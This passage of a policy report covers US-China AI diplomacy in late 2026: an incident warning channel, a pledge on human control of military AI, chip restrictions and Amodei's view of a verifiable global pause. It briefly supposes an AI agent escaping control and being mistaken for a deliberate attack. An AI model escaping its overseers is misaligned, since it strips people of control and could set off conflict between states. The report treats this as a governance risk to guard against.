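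At their meeting in Washington later in September, Trump and Xi agreed on two modest steps, a regular dialogue on AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence") and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese government published almost identical descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

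A warning channel can prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those details matter because officials may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

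Governments can also share only the incidents they know about. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the July breach, so under a similar rule the United States might have been unable to tell China about it until OpenAI chose to disclose it. The channel will work better if both countries require their developers to report such incidents to their own governments.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend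 that pledge to other major military operations.

These agreements are shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. Exchanging views requires little of governments, and most generals already want a person to approve a major attack. The military pledge would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a machine recommended. The talks may still be useful if officials use them to settle definitions and build the working relationships that a more demanding agreement would need.

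The US and China continued to compete over chips during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

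In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The repeated game supports this only if both countries can detect a breach quickly and neither gains a lasting lead from it. Neither country has yet accepted the inspections this would require.

On 6 December Amodei wrote that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, but not a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. He thought the chances of a global pause were "very low", especially of one that lasted long, but that governments should try (International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026)). He considered a partial slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own developers, export controls and better security would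 hold China back, and China might restrain its companies for its own political reasons. Most of this plan needs no treaty, but it depends on the United States having a large enough lead to slow down and still stay ahead.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also had to settle a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
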